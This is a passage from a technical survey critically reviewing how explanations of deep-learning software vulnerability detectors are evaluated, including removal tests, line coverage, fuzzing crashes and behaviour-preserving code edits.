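In 2024, Cheng and colleagues published both measurements for many detectors. Devign, Reveal, IVDetect and DeepWuKong work on graphs, while VulDeePecker, SySeVR and TokenLSTM work on token sequences. SySeVR extends VulDeePecker by starting slices from more kinds of statement and following control flow as well as data flow. TokenLSTM processes whole functions.

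LIME, SHAP, LRP, gradient times input, and DeepLIFT explain the sequence detectors. GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, GNN-LRP, GradCAM, and a graph version of DeepLIFT explain the graph detectors. PGExplainer trains a small network to predict which edges matter, GNN-LRP scores paths through the graph, and GradCAM weights the last layer's node features by their gradients.

The code comes from six types of weakness in SARD and from the Fan dataset. A script labels SARD's fixing lines, because most SARD flaws have a standard repair. In the Fan dataset, the labels cover the lines the repair deleted and the lines connected to them through data or control flow. The study explains only vulnerable snippets that the detector flagged, with $k$ set to 1, 3, 5 or 7. As a control, it averages five random choices.

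The results for SySeVR with the top seven tokens show how far the two measures diverge.

| Explainer | SARD: fall in score | SARD: fixing coverage | Fan: fall in score | Fan: fixing coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.86 | 21% | 0.22 | 3% |
| LRP | 0.69 | 18% | 0.12 | 2% |
| Gradient × input | 0.65 | 19% | 0.09 | 3% |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 24% | 0.14 | 5% |
| DeepLIFT | 0.42 | 25% | 0.09 | 4% |
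| Random | 0.13 | 15% | 0.01 | 3% |
| Ceiling | – | 86% | – | 28% |

On SARD, removing the seven tokens LIME highlights lowers SySeVR's score by 0.86, compared with 0.13 for random tokens. SySeVR therefore depends on those tokens, but they cover only 21% of the fixing-line tokens, 6 percentage points more than a random choice. DeepLIFT has the highest coverage but the weakest effect on the detector, so choosing an explainer by coverage would mean choosing the one least faithful to SySeVR.

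On the Fan dataset, every explainer's coverage is close to the random level. Part of the difference between the datasets comes from the length of the code. Random tokens cover $k/N$ on average, so the table's random coverage of 15% on SARD and 3% on the Fan dataset implies inputs of roughly 50 and 230 tokens. Seven tokens are a smaller share of the longer inputs, which may also explain some of LIME's drop from 0.86 to 0.22. The detectors' lower accuracy on the Fan dataset may contribute too.

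For the graph detectors, too, higher removal scores did not mean better coverage of the triggering nodes. DeepLIFT had the highest removal scores on DeepWuKong and Reveal but covered fewer triggering nodes than a random choice. GradCAM had lower removal scores than DeepLIFT on DeepWuKong but covered about 80% of the triggering nodes. On SARD, GNNExplainer's removal scores for IVDetect stayed between 0.74 and 0.92, while its coverage of triggering nodes ranged from 7% to 64%.

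The fix for a flaw in the command-line tool curl changes `len -= cut` to `len -= cut + 1`. Reveal correctly flags the function, but none of the five graph explainers highlights that line. A developer who relied on the highlights would look in the wrong place, and couldn't tell whether Reveal ignored the line or used it and the explainers missed that.

### Random nodes and the keep-only score

For the graph detectors, Cheng and colleagues also measure what happens when only the highlighted nodes remain. Their version of this measure, fidelity−, is one minus the fall in the detector's score, so higher is better, unlike sufficiency as defined earlier. Random nodes also score high on fidelity−. On the Fan dataset, they have high fidelity− but low removal scores. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the fidelity− scores are inflated, and they mainly use removal for the rest of the study.

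One possible reason is that their operator hides only the features of the masked nodes and leaves every edge in place, so the detector still receives the full shape of the graph, whichever nodes the explainer keeps. The formula can also give an uncertain detector a high keep-only score even when its label changes. If the detector's score falls from 0.60 to 0.40, the label changes to "safe", but the keep-only score is still 0.80. Running the detector on a graph with every node masked would show how much of the keep-only score comes from the edges alone.

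### Label-flipping edits that miss the vulnerability

Cheng and colleagues next look for artefacts without using an explainer. For each flagged snippet, they perturb 100 random sets of one to three tokens or nodes, one set at a time, and record whether the label flips. Their vulnerability-unrelated ratio is the share of label-flipping edits that touch neither a triggering nor a fixing line. It ranges from 43% to 90% across the seven detectors.

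The ratio needs a control before it can be strong evidence of artefacts, and the study doesn't report one. Most random edits miss the labelled lines because most of the code lies elsewhere. If those lines hold a fifth of the tokens, an edit to one random token misses them 80% of the time, an edit to two about 64%, and an edit to three about 51%, which averages 65%. A detector whose prediction flipped equally often wherever the edit fell would have a ratio of 65%, and one with a ratio of 43% would be more sensitive to the labelled lines than to other code. Comparing how often edits inside and outside the labelled lines flip the prediction would remove this problem.

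The ratio also doesn't reflect how often flips occur. A detector with two flips in 100 edits, one of them outside the labelled lines, scores 50%, the same as a detector with 80 flips, 40 of them outside. In the SARD example, an edit to the 100 in line 6 also counts as unrelated, although that number determines how much the program copies.

A preprocessing fault in DeepWuKong gives clearer evidence of an artefact. DeepWuKong replaces variable names with numbered placeholders, but it gave the same variable different numbers in a vulnerable function and its repaired version. It classified both correctly, then misclassified both when Cheng and colleagues reordered the variables and so changed their numbers. The numbering does not affect whether the code is safe, so at least on this pair the detector used a feature that it should have ignored. Studies that rename variables systematically can show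 how common this problem is.

### Masking the labelled lines

Masking the labelled lines and recording the fall in a detector's score also tests whether the detector uses those lines. This needs no explainer, so a small fall can't be caused by a poor one. Cheng and colleagues ran this test on three detectors, using functions from two SARD weakness types. They tested each detector in its original form and after retraining on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions with the same number of lines. Such pairs differ little outside the lines changed by the fix, so the retrained detector has fewer artefacts to learn.

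| Detector | Triggering lines masked: original / retrained | Fixing lines masked: original / retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal | 0.094 / 0.040 | 0.179 / 0.154 |
| IVDetect | 0.030 / 0.001 | 0.214 / 0.297 |
| TokenLSTM | 0.140 / 0.114 | 0.527 / 0.590 |

All three detectors depend more on the fixing lines than on the triggering lines, as Cheng and colleagues expected. An explainer that highlights few of the triggering lines for IVDetect may therefore still be faithful, because masking those lines hardly changes the detector's output. Retraining increased the effect of the fixing lines for IVDetect and TokenLSTM but not for Reveal. Masked code is unlike the training data, so the large gap between fixing and triggering lines is more reliable than the exact values.

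### Repairs that the detectors had not seen

A detector's prediction can depend on a fixing line even if the detector has not learned what makes the code vulnerable. Cheng and colleagues selected 100 correctly flagged samples from each SARD weakness type and repaired them by hand in unfamiliar ways. In the program above, one new repair shrinks `dest` to 50 characters and another limits the copy in line 9 to 50. The repairs used only tokens that already occurred in SARD, so that none would be unknown to a detector.

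| Detector | Hand-repaired samples classified as safe |
|---|---|
| IVDetect | 32% |
| Devign | 20% |
| Reveal | 19% |
| SySeVR | 19% |
| VulDeePecker | 14% |
| TokenLSTM | 11% |
| DeepWuKong | 10% |

These figures are 55 to 87 percentage points lower than those for the dataset's own repairs. The detectors had apparently learned what SARD's standard repairs look like rather than what makes the code safe. The test is demanding because the detector had flagged every sample before it was repaired, so a detector that missed the change would flag the code again. Still, a developer would want the warning to disappear after a valid repair.

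The result also makes high coverage weaker evidence that a detector is good. Suppose a detector has learned only that `new char[50]` means "vulnerable" and `new char[100]` means "safe". A faithful explainer would highlight line 3 and get good fixing coverage, although the detector never compares the buffer size with anything. The artefact lies on the fixing line itself, so neither coverage nor a removal test would reveal it.

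### Are removal scores unsuitable for detectors?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that removal scores are unsuitable for judging explanations of vulnerability detectors. They argue that edits unrelated to the vulnerability can flip a detector's label, so an explanation can get a high removal score by highlighting unrelated code. They add that removal scores vary widely between detectors and datasets, and that after retraining, the scores often fell while fixing coverage rose.

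The first argument is sound if an explanation is meant to locate the flaw, but not if it is meant to be faithful to the detector. If SySeVR's prediction depends on seven tokens that have nothing to do with the flaw, a faithful explainer has to highlight them, and a test that rewards it for doing so is working correctly. The low coverage is then a finding about SySeVR. This reading requires that the score doesn't fall just because removing tokens damages the input. On SARD, removing random tokens lowers the score by 0.13 and removing LIME's tokens lowers it by 0.86, so most of the larger fall comes from the choice of tokens, although random tokens don't control for every kind of damage.

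The values should differ between detectors, because detectors differ in confidence and input length, so this variation is less of a problem than it appears. The order of the explainers matters more, and it is fairly steady for the sequence detectors. With seven tokens, DeepLIFT is last or joint last in all six combinations of detector and dataset, while LIME is first or joint first in five and 0.02 behind the leader in the sixth. The order changes more for the graph detectors.

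The retraining result compares two different detectors, the original and the retrained one. For Reveal, DeepLIFT's removal score with seven nodes fell from 0.74 to 0.51 after retraining, while its fixing coverage rose from 73% to 80%. But masking the fixing lines, which involves no explainer, also affected Reveal slightly less after retraining, so the retrained network may react less to any missing node. In the retrained Reveal, the explainers' order by removal score matches their order by fixing coverage, apart from a tie for first place in coverage, as one would expect if artefacts had caused the earlier disagreement.

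IVDetect doesn't fit this pattern. On the retrained detector, DeepLIFT had the highest removal score of the five explainers and the lowest fixing coverage. Masking the three nodes it ranked highest lowered the detector's score by 0.87, while masking the fixing lines lowered it by 0.30. The retrained IVDetect therefore seems to depend heavily on code outside the repair, and DeepLIFT correctly highlights that code. The evidence would be stronger with a random control, but the study reports none for this experiment.

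Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rigorously study whether the explainers describe the detectors accurately. Their results support only the conclusion that a removal score doesn't show whether an explanation helps to find the vulnerability, which is narrower than the conclusion they draw. The hand repairs and the placeholder numbering show that the detectors have learned unsuitable features, and a removal test has to allow an explainer to expose such features.

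### Detection Alignment

Line coverage depends on the choice of $k$. In 2025, Pintore and colleagues proposed Detection Alignment (DA), which uses the scores of all lines. They add up the token scores on each line and rescale the sums so that line $l$ has a score $r_l$ between 0 and 1. With $g_l = 1$ for a vulnerable line and $g_l = 0$ for any other,

$$DA = \frac{\sum_l \min(r_l, g_l)}{\sum_l \max(r_l, g_l)}$$

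DA is the total score of the vulnerable lines divided by the sum of the number of vulnerable lines and the total score of all the other lines. It is 1 only if every vulnerable line scores 1 and every other line scores 0. A vulnerable function that the detector misses counts as 0.

Pintore and colleagues trained CodeBERT, LineVul and CodeT5-Small separately on each of three datasets: the Fan dataset, the Devign dataset, which was released with the Devign detector, and PrimeVul, a newer dataset that removes duplicates and many wrong labels. They tested all the trained models on 18,864 functions from the Fan dataset, 1,005 of them vulnerable. The line scores come from attention in the first or last layer, from AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, and from Integrated Gradients.

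| Training data | Detector | F1 | Attention, first layer | Attention, last layer | AttnLRP | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan | CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.094 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Fan | LineVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| Fan | CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Devign | CodeBERT | 0.13 | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.109 | 0.105 |
| Devign | LineVul | 0.11 | 0.128 | 0.091 | 0.116 | 0.112 |
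| Devign | CodeT5 | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.131 | 0.138 |
| PrimeVul | CodeBERT | 0.17 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| PrimeVul | CodeT5 | 0.29 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.006 |

LineVul trained on PrimeVul is missing because its F1 score was below 0.01. No DA value exceeds 0.14, and Pintore and colleagues conclude that non-vulnerable lines drive the predictions. CodeT5 trained on the Devign dataset has the highest DA but is one of the worst detectors. Its F1 is 0.10, the same as a detector would get by flagging every function in this test set. Flagging everything also avoids the zeros that DA assigns to missed functions, and DA doesn't penalize false alarms, so a useless detector can have a high DA.

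It is hard to judge how low these values are without a random control. If the line scores were random numbers between 0 and 1, DA would be about $G/(L+G)$ for a function with $L$ lines, $G$ of them vulnerable. That gives 0.05 when one line in 20 is vulnerable and 0.13 when three are. A DA of 0.12 could therefore be well above chance on one set of functions and at chance on another.

One of the paper's examples shows how strict the scale is. The vulnerable line, a call to `strcpy`, has a score of 0.354, and the other lines' scores add up to 7.39, so DA is 0.354/8.39 = 0.042. Even if the `strcpy` line had the maximum score of 1, DA would be 1/8.39 = 0.12, because attention spreads its scores over many lines. Truncation lowers the values further, since a vulnerable line beyond the 512-token limit gets no score.

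In the same example, CodeBERT trained on the Devign dataset flags the function correctly, but first-layer attention is higher on other lines, including a call to `memcpy`. Pintore and colleagues suspect an artefact, because `memcpy` occurs in 766 vulnerable samples of that dataset and `strcpy` in only 36. These counts don't establish one, since `memcpy` would not help predict the label if it were just as common in safe functions. Masking the two calls in turn would show which one the prediction depends on.

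Pintore and colleagues note that low alignment may come from the explainer, and suggest using separate evaluations to choose a good one. All four of their scoring methods give low values, which is weak evidence against a faulty explainer. But the four methods could share a fault, and a removal test with a random control would be more direct evidence. The drop in F1 on unfamiliar data also suggests that the detectors rely on features specific to one dataset, although wrong labels may explain part of the drop. Pintore and colleagues cite an estimate that only 24% of the vulnerable labels in the Devign dataset are correct.

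### Crashes as an answer key

Labels from repairs are also missing when a repair only adds code, because the vulnerable version then contains no changed line that an explainer could find. One example is a flaw in the XML library Libxml2. The library counts a string's characters in a variable that can overflow and become negative if the string is very long. The program then reserves too little memory and crashes when `memcpy` writes past the end. The repair only adds a check for a negative size.

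*Hunting for Truth* (Ganz, Rall and colleagues, 2023) proposed locating the flaw by crashing the program. It uses a directed fuzzer, which generates many inputs and favours those that bring execution closer to chosen lines.

1. Run the detector and the explainer, and take the ten highest-scoring lines of each function.
2. Direct the fuzzer towards those lines for one hour and collect the inputs that crash the program.
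3. Run each of these inputs again in a debugger that pauses whenever execution reaches a highlighted line.
4. Record how many crashes the fuzzer found per execution path, what share of the highlighted lines ran before the crash, and how far from the crash they ran.

Ganz and colleagues call the place of the crash local ground truth. They used it to compare four explainers on the graph detectors Devign and Reveal, along with two detectors that produce their own line scores, LineVul and VulDeeLocator. The test programs were known vulnerable versions of Libxml2 (65), the Flash library Libming (69) and the image library Giflib (8). The random control picks lines from functions known to contain a flaw, which makes it harder to beat.

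| Source of the highlighted lines | Share that ran before the crash | Mean distance to the crash |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 15.5% | 0.084 s |
| SmoothGrad | 11.1% | 0.077 s |
| VulDeeLocator | 10.5% | 0.094 s |
| PGExplainer | 10.0% | 0.088 s |
| LineVul | 10.0% | 0.084 s |
| GradCAM | 9.3% | 0.097 s |
| Random | 8.2% | 0.124 s |

GNNExplainer ranks first by share, and SmoothGrad ranks first by distance. All the methods beat the random control on average, but even for GNNExplainer, only about 1.5 of the ten highlighted lines ran before the crash, compared with 0.8 for random lines. The results are less clear for crashes per path. In Libming with Devign, random lines did better than PGExplainer and SmoothGrad.

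Comparing explanations with the crash avoids mistakes in the labels, but it has other limits. A fuzzer can't confirm a flaw that doesn't crash the program or that it fails to reach within the hour. Lines at the start of a function usually run before any crash, so an explainer that favours them gets credit whether or not they matter. The explanation also directs the search, so different explainers may lead the fuzzer to different crashes, and the crashes used to score an explanation partly depend on that explanation.

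Ganz and colleagues measure what they call veracity, the degree to which the highlighted lines correspond to the vulnerability, and consider it more important than removal scores. They compare a detector that relies on artefacts to a classifier that recognises boats by the water around them. Removing the water lowers the classifier's score a lot, even though water is not what makes something a boat, and they present this as a weakness of the removal test. But this is the right result for a test of faithfulness, because the classifier does rely on the water and an explanation that highlighted the boat would not show this.

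The aims of locating the crash and explaining the detector's prediction conflict in the Libxml2 example. SmoothGrad highlights the line that increases the character count and the line that returns it. When Ganz and colleagues removed both, Reveal no longer flagged the code. GNNExplainer highlights the line that reserves the memory, which is closer to the crash, but removing it did not change Reveal's prediction. GNNExplainer would therefore be more helpful to a developer looking for the crash, while SmoothGrad better explains the prediction according to the removal test. Removing two random lines as a control would show whether SmoothGrad's choice of lines mattered or whether removing any two lines would have the same effect.

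## Editing the program so that it stays valid code

Editing the program so that it still compiles avoids much of the damage that deleting or masking tokens does to code. It can also test things that deleting or masking can't, such as whether the detector's output changes when a correct buffer size replaces a wrong one.

A preserving edit, such as renaming a variable, changes only the surface of the code and keeps the vulnerability. A repair, such as adding a bounds check, removes the vulnerability and changes as little else as possible. A good detector still flags the code after a preserving edit but stops flagging it after a repair.

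*Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (Risse and Böhme, 2023) lists the usual edits that preserve a program's behavior, including renaming identifiers, inserting statements that never run, swapping a statement for an equivalent one, reordering unrelated statements and deleting comments. Risse and Böhme also checked that their own edits did not make the code less natural, using cross-entropy, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text.

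### Predicting the effect of an edit

An explanation should be tested by whether someone who knows the highlighted tokens can predict which edits will change the detector's score. It should not be judged by what a good detector would do, because a faithful explanation of a bad detector should let that person predict the detector's mistakes.

1. List several preserving edits and several repairs.
2. For each edit, note whether it changes a highlighted token. If it does, predict that the score will change. If it doesn't, predict that the score will stay about the same. Decide beforehand how large a difference counts as a change.
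3. Run the detector on each edited program.
4. Count the correct predictions, and do the same for a rival explanation or for randomly chosen tokens.

The buffer overflow from the first section, where `memmove` copies 100 characters into a space for 50, can serve as an example if its four lines are treated as the whole program. Suppose a detector that reads names and numbers as written gives this program a score of 0.92 for "vulnerable". One explainer highlights `wmemset`, and another highlights `memmove` and the 100 that sets the copy length. A score difference of 0.10 or more counts as a change. All scores in the table are invented.

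| Edit | Vulnerability | Prediction from `wmemset` | Prediction from `memmove` and the 100 | Invented score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename `data` to `buffer` | Kept | Same | Same | 0.90 |
| Fill `source` with a loop instead of `wmemset` | Kept | Changes | Same | 0.41 |
| Copy 50 characters instead of 100 | Removed | Same | Changes | 0.89 |
| Reserve room for 100 characters in `data` | Removed | Same | Same | 0.90 |

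The `wmemset` explanation is right about all four edits, and the other explanation is right about two. The detector itself does badly, because it still flags both repaired programs and misses the overflow once a loop fills `source`. Only the second and third edits distinguish the two explanations, so a tester who used only edits like the first and fourth couldn't tell which explanation is better.

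A token's score measures its effect compared with a blank or a baseline, not with the token that replaces it. The detector may treat 50 and 100 alike, so swapping them could have no effect even if the number matters. The loop also adds tokens, which might push the prediction towards "safe". Adding a similar harmless loop while keeping `wmemset` would show whether the fall to 0.41 came from the missing call or from the new loop.

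Adding a bound check before the copy leaves every highlighted token in place. The highlights cover only tokens already in the program, so a fall in score after this repair is not evidence against either explanation.

The edit must also change the detector's input. The rebuilt VulDeePecker replaces variable names and numbers with placeholders, so three of the four edits in the table would leave its input unchanged. Truncation can have the same effect. CodeBERT reads only the first 510 tokens, and *Mitigating fix reversal* (Bian, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the whole repair lies beyond that point in 79% of the vulnerable functions in PrimeVul's training set that are longer than 4,000 tokens. Comparing the detector's input, rather than the source code, before and after each edit catches both problems.

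### Both kinds of edit on five detectors

In *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025) used preserving edits and repairs to test DeepWuKong, Reveal, LineVul, SySeVR and DeepDFA, a graph network that receives only a summary of the data flow. They trained all five detectors on SARD and focused on its ten most common types of weakness, which occur in 6,525 of 22,080 files.

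To generate the edits automatically, they wrote a rule for each type of weakness. The rule for a miscalculated buffer size is

$$LEN_d < n$$

where $LEN_d$ is the size of the destination and $n$ the amount that the program writes to it. A tool finds the lines that set the two values. The preserving edits reduce $LEN_d$ by one or increase $n$ by one, so the overflow remains. The repairs raise $LEN_d$ to $n$ or lower $n$ to $LEN_d$. In one SARD program, for example, the destination has 10 bytes and the program copies ten integers, which take up 40 bytes on most machines. A destination of 9 bytes preserves the flaw, and one of 40 bytes repairs it.

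Das and colleagues also made preserving edits unrelated to the flaw. For the graph-based detectors, they inserted either an empty print statement or the line `if(0==1) return;`, whose return never runs, at the start of every function.

On average across detectors and types of weakness, about 2% of the rule-based preserving edits changed the prediction, and about 84% of the repairs left the "vulnerable" verdict in place. The table gives these averages for each detector, weighting each type of weakness equally. It also shows how the inserted lines affected recall, the share of vulnerable functions that the detector finds.

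| Detector | Flaw kept, prediction changed | Flaw removed, verdict kept | Recall after empty print | Recall after unreachable return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWuKong | 1.4% | 71.9% | −0.7% | −29.0% |
| Reveal | 1.3% | 89.9% | −18.4% | −21.4% |
| DeepDFA | 2.4% | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LineVul | 0.0% | 100.0% | – | – |
| SySeVR | 6.2% | 69.7% | – | – |

The 2% may not show robustness, because many of these edits only change a number by one. A detector that ignored numbers would pass all of those edits, but it would also miss every repair that only corrects a number. LineVul's results are exactly what a detector that ignores every edit would produce. Inserting lines is a harder test, which two of the three graph-based detectors fail.

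The dataset may explain why the unreachable return matters. Das and colleagues found 326 SARD files whose repaired version contains a condition that can never be true, such as `if(5!=5)`. DeepWuKong and Reveal may have learned that such a condition indicates a repair. DeepDFA would not detect the inserted line, because it doesn't change the data flow.

Cheng and colleagues also found that their hand-written repairs left most verdicts unchanged. Das and colleagues generated their edits by rule, so they could test far more programs.

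### When an explanation highlights the flaw

Although the study by Das and colleagues tests only detectors, it gives a reason to doubt explanations that highlight the flaw. Suppose an explainer highlights the wrong buffer size as the reason for LineVul's prediction. A reader will infer that LineVul detected the error. But none of the repairs in the study changed LineVul's prediction, so that inference is probably false even if the highlight is accurate in a narrower sense.

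The verdict could stay the same after the repair for several reasons. The highlight may be wrong. The detector may use the number but treat 10 and 40 the same. Or the repair may lower the score without taking it below the threshold, perhaps because other code also supports the verdict. Das and colleagues recorded predicted labels, which can't distinguish these cases, so one would have to repair the snippet and check its score.

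Highlighting a call such as `memcpy` is easier to reconcile with their results, because the repairs to buffer sizes leave the call in place. A detector that flags every `memcpy` would still flag the repaired code, and highlighting the call would be a faithful explanation. It would still mislead a developer who took it to mean that the detector had checked the sizes.

Repairs can also make a highlight more credible. For risky input functions such as `fgets`, Das and colleagues tested only edits that removed the risky call. These edits changed every prediction by DeepWuKong and SySeVR, but none by LineVul or Reveal. A highlighted `fgets` is therefore a plausible explanation of SySeVR's prediction but a doubtful one of LineVul's, even if the code and the highlight are the same.

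### Changing names and adding calls that never run

The choice of preserving edit can greatly change a detector's output. An earlier study, *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection* (Rahman, Ceka and colleagues, 2024), describes a function with a memory leak that CodeBERT flagged with a probability of 0.95. Renaming the function's variables `s`, `nbits` and `inverse` to `out1`, `dst0` and `out0` lowered the probability to 0.23.

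To choose new variable names, the researchers counted how often each name occurs in vulnerable and in safe training functions. They then gave each test function names that are common in the opposite class and absent from its own class. In a second experiment, they inserted calls to library functions that are common in the opposite class, inside blocks that never run. As controls, they used random names and random dead code.

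The table gives F1 scores for CodeBERT and UniXcoder, another transformer pretrained on code. The renaming row uses the five most common names of the opposite class.

| Edit | CodeBERT, Devign data | CodeBERT, Fan data | UniXcoder, Devign data | UniXcoder, Fan data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Random names | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Names from the opposite class | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
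| Random dead code | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Dead calls from the opposite class | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.11 |

Random names hardly affect the detectors, but names and calls from the opposite class do affect them. A tester who tried only random names would wrongly conclude that names don't matter.

Rahman and colleagues infer that CodeBERT associated `s`, `nbits` and `inverse` with vulnerable code and the replacement names with safe code. The fall in the score from 0.95 to 0.23 doesn't establish that CodeBERT associated the original names with vulnerable code. They may have contributed nothing, while the new names pushed the score down. In that case, an explainer that gave the original names scores near zero would be faithful. Renaming the variables to neutral words would separate the two effects. The results for random names suggest that the new names account for much of the fall, at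 least on average.

They also tried to make the detectors ignore such features. Their method combines the function with features from 40 randomly chosen training functions, one at a time, and averages the 40 predictions, which should cancel out the influence of particular names and calls. Against the dead calls, it raised UniXcoder's F1 from 0.35 to 0.57 on the Devign dataset, but only from 0.09 to 0.14 on Fan.

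Later results depend on how a detector treats names. Das and colleagues replaced names with placeholders, which lowered LineVul's precision by 68% but lowered precision by only 7% for SySeVR, whose preprocessing already replaces names. F1 can also hide the direction of an effect. *LLMxCPG* (2025), which presents a detector combining a language model with program graphs, reports that behavior-preserving edits on PrimeVul lowered precision and raised recall. The edits apparently made this detector more likely to classify code as vulnerable.

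### Training on pairs that differ in the flaw

One remedy for detectors that ignore repairs is to train them on many pairs of similar functions with opposite labels. Egea, Halder and Dutta (2025) did this in *VISION* for improper input validation, the weakness of using outside data without checking it. They asked the language model GPT-4o-mini to change functions from PrimeVul as little as possible, making safe ones vulnerable and vulnerable ones safe, which produced 13,778 pairs. They then trained a detector based on Devign on different mixtures of original and rewritten functions, and tested every version on the same held-out pairs.

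When trained only on original functions, the detector classified both functions correctly in 4.5% of pairs and called both safe in 95.4%. It classified both correctly in 95.8% of pairs when trained on equal shares of original and rewritten functions.

The size of this gain is hard to interpret because the detector may be recognising the rewriting instead of the vulnerability. GPT-4o-mini wrote 13,349 of the 13,778 vulnerable functions in the dataset but only 429 of the safe ones. If the test pairs have the same proportions, a detector that only recognised the language model's rewriting would get about 97% of the pairs right and reverse the labels in the other 3%. The detector trained on equal shares reversed 3.8%, which is close to that 3%.

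Egea and colleagues repeated training examples to balance the labels, which may discourage this shortcut. The detector trained on 60% originals is better evidence that the method works, because it got 93.7% of the pairs right and reversed none. Recognising the rewriting would not by itself explain this result.

They then measured how training affected the explanations from Illuminati, an explainer for graph networks used in security. The distance between the average explanation of a safe function and that of a vulnerable one rose from 0.0006 with originals alone to 0.0016 with equal shares, which they interpret as clearer reasoning. But the distance was only 0.0001 with 60% or 70% originals, although those detectors were slightly more accurate. The variance of explanations within each class barely changed across the mixtures.

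Another measure is how much the explainer's score for one node changes when another node is removed from the graph. If node $j$ scores $a_j$ on the full graph and $b_{ij}$ without node $i$, the measure is $|a_j - b_{ij}|$. Egea and colleagues computed it for a function that uses an unchecked value, `mode`, to pick an entry from the array `profile_mode_names`. With originals alone, the largest effects centred on `EPERM`, a standard error code unrelated to the flaw. With equal shares, removing `profile_mode_names` clearly changed the scores of related nodes.

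This is the result one would hope for, but it covers only one function. The measure also compares the explainer's scores with one another, not with the detector's output, so it doesn't show that either explanation is faithful. A more direct test could use the pairs by starting from the vulnerable version, undoing each changed statement separately, and checking whether the detector's score changes most for the statements that Illuminati ranks highest.

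### A repair changes more than the flaw

Adding a bound check inserts a condition, a comparison and perhaps a return statement. It also makes the function longer, and length alone can affect a detector's score. Bian and colleagues found that in PrimeVul's training set, 0.27% of the shortest fifth of functions are vulnerable, compared with 9.38% of the longest fifth. Repairs lengthen the function in 81% of the training pairs. A detector that has learned to associate length with vulnerability will therefore tend to give a function a higher score after a repair.

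CodeBERT gave the vulnerable version the higher score in only 41.9% of 564 test pairs, worse than guessing. In one pair, from a function that reads ZIP files, it flagged the repaired version but not the vulnerable one. Adding comments of the same length to the vulnerable version also raised its score above the threshold.

Bian and colleagues use such padding to separate length from content. Let $x^+$ be the vulnerable function, $x^-$ the repaired one, and $\tilde{x}$ the vulnerable function padded to the length of the repaired one. With $s$ as the detector's score,

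$$s(x^+) - s(x^-) = \bigl[s(\tilde{x}) - s(x^-)\bigr] + \bigl[s(x^+) - s(\tilde{x})\bigr]$$

The first bracket compares the content at equal length, and the second measures the effect of the padding. In an invented example, the vulnerable function scores 0.60, the padded one 0.75 and the repaired one 0.65. The repair appears to raise the score by 0.05, so a tester might reject an explanation that highlighted the flaw. At equal length, however, the repair lowers the score by 0.10.

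The result of the comparison depends on the type of padding, even when the lengths match. Among 133 pairs whose lengths could be matched exactly, CodeBERT ranked the vulnerable version higher in 12% before padding. After padding, it did so in 83% with real comments from other functions, 71% with unused variables, 51% with comments written by a language model and 28% with rows of hyphens. The choice of removal operator affects a removal test in much the same way. Using several fillers shows whether a conclusion depends on one of them.

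Another useful control is an edit that looks like a repair but leaves the flaw in place, such as a bound check with the wrong bound. If the correct and incorrect checks lower the detector's score equally, the detector is responding to the presence of a check rather than to what it does. Bian and colleagues list this comparison as future work.

### Checking that an edit does what it should

An edit meant to preserve a program's behaviour can change it by mistake. A new name may clash with an existing one, and two statements that look unrelated may depend on each other. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) examined 39 published edits that were supposed to keep a program's meaning. It applied them to functions from the Devign dataset and checked the results by hand, usually for about 20 functions per edit. It kept only the 16 edits for which this check found no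 errors.

Das and colleagues checked their edits on a sample of 363 files to see whether the preserving edits kept the vulnerability and the repairs removed it. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) gets stronger evidence by running the program. It rebuilds each edited project, runs the project's own tests, and replays an input known to trigger the flaw. After a repair, that input should no longer trigger the flaw, though another input still might. This check requires a project that builds and a known triggering input, and datasets of separate functions often have neither.

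### Choosing among endless edits

A tester cannot try every possible edit. Zhu and colleagues analysed about 2,000 real changes to C and C++ projects and catalogued 48 recurring edits, such as moving repeated statements into a helper function. They applied the 21 most frequent ones to projects with known flaws and tested AI agents, which search a whole project and have to produce an input that triggers the flaw. One agent, GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's Codex, succeeded on 63.3% of the original projects, 49.7% after artificial edits of the kind used in earlier robustness tests, and 36.8% after edits from the catalogue. These agents work differently from a detector that classifies one function, but the gap between the last two rates shows that tests using renaming and dead code can understate how sensitive a system is to the form of the code.

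*Auto-SPT* (2025) describes a search for the combination of preserving edits that most disturbs a clone detector, a model that recognises copies of the same program. Such a search is useful for finding weaknesses in a model, but it doesn't solve the problem for explanations. An explanation of one prediction covers a handful of tokens, so a long enough search will probably find some edit whose effect it fails to predict. It is therefore practical here too to state in advance which family of edits a claim of faithfulness covers, as Madsen and colleagues require. For instance, a tester could claim that an explainer predicts the effect of renaming variables and correcting buffer sizes to within 0.10, then test that claim on edits of both kinds that weren't used to choose the explainer.

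## Testing whether the detector follows a human-readable rule

The effect of an edit is easier to predict from a rule than from a list of tokens. For example, the rule "flag a copy into a fixed-size buffer if no length check comes before it" covers snippets that nobody has tested, and a programmer can apply it without running the detector. But a rule can give the same labels as a detector on thousands of snippets even if the detector reaches them in another way.

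### Searching for tokens that act together

*Interpreting Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detector Predictions Based on Heuristic Searching* (Zou et al., 2021) presents an early framework for explaining vulnerability detectors with rules as well as tokens. For each prediction, the framework searches for a small number of tokens that contribute strongly to the detector's output. It can also produce rules that security experts understand.

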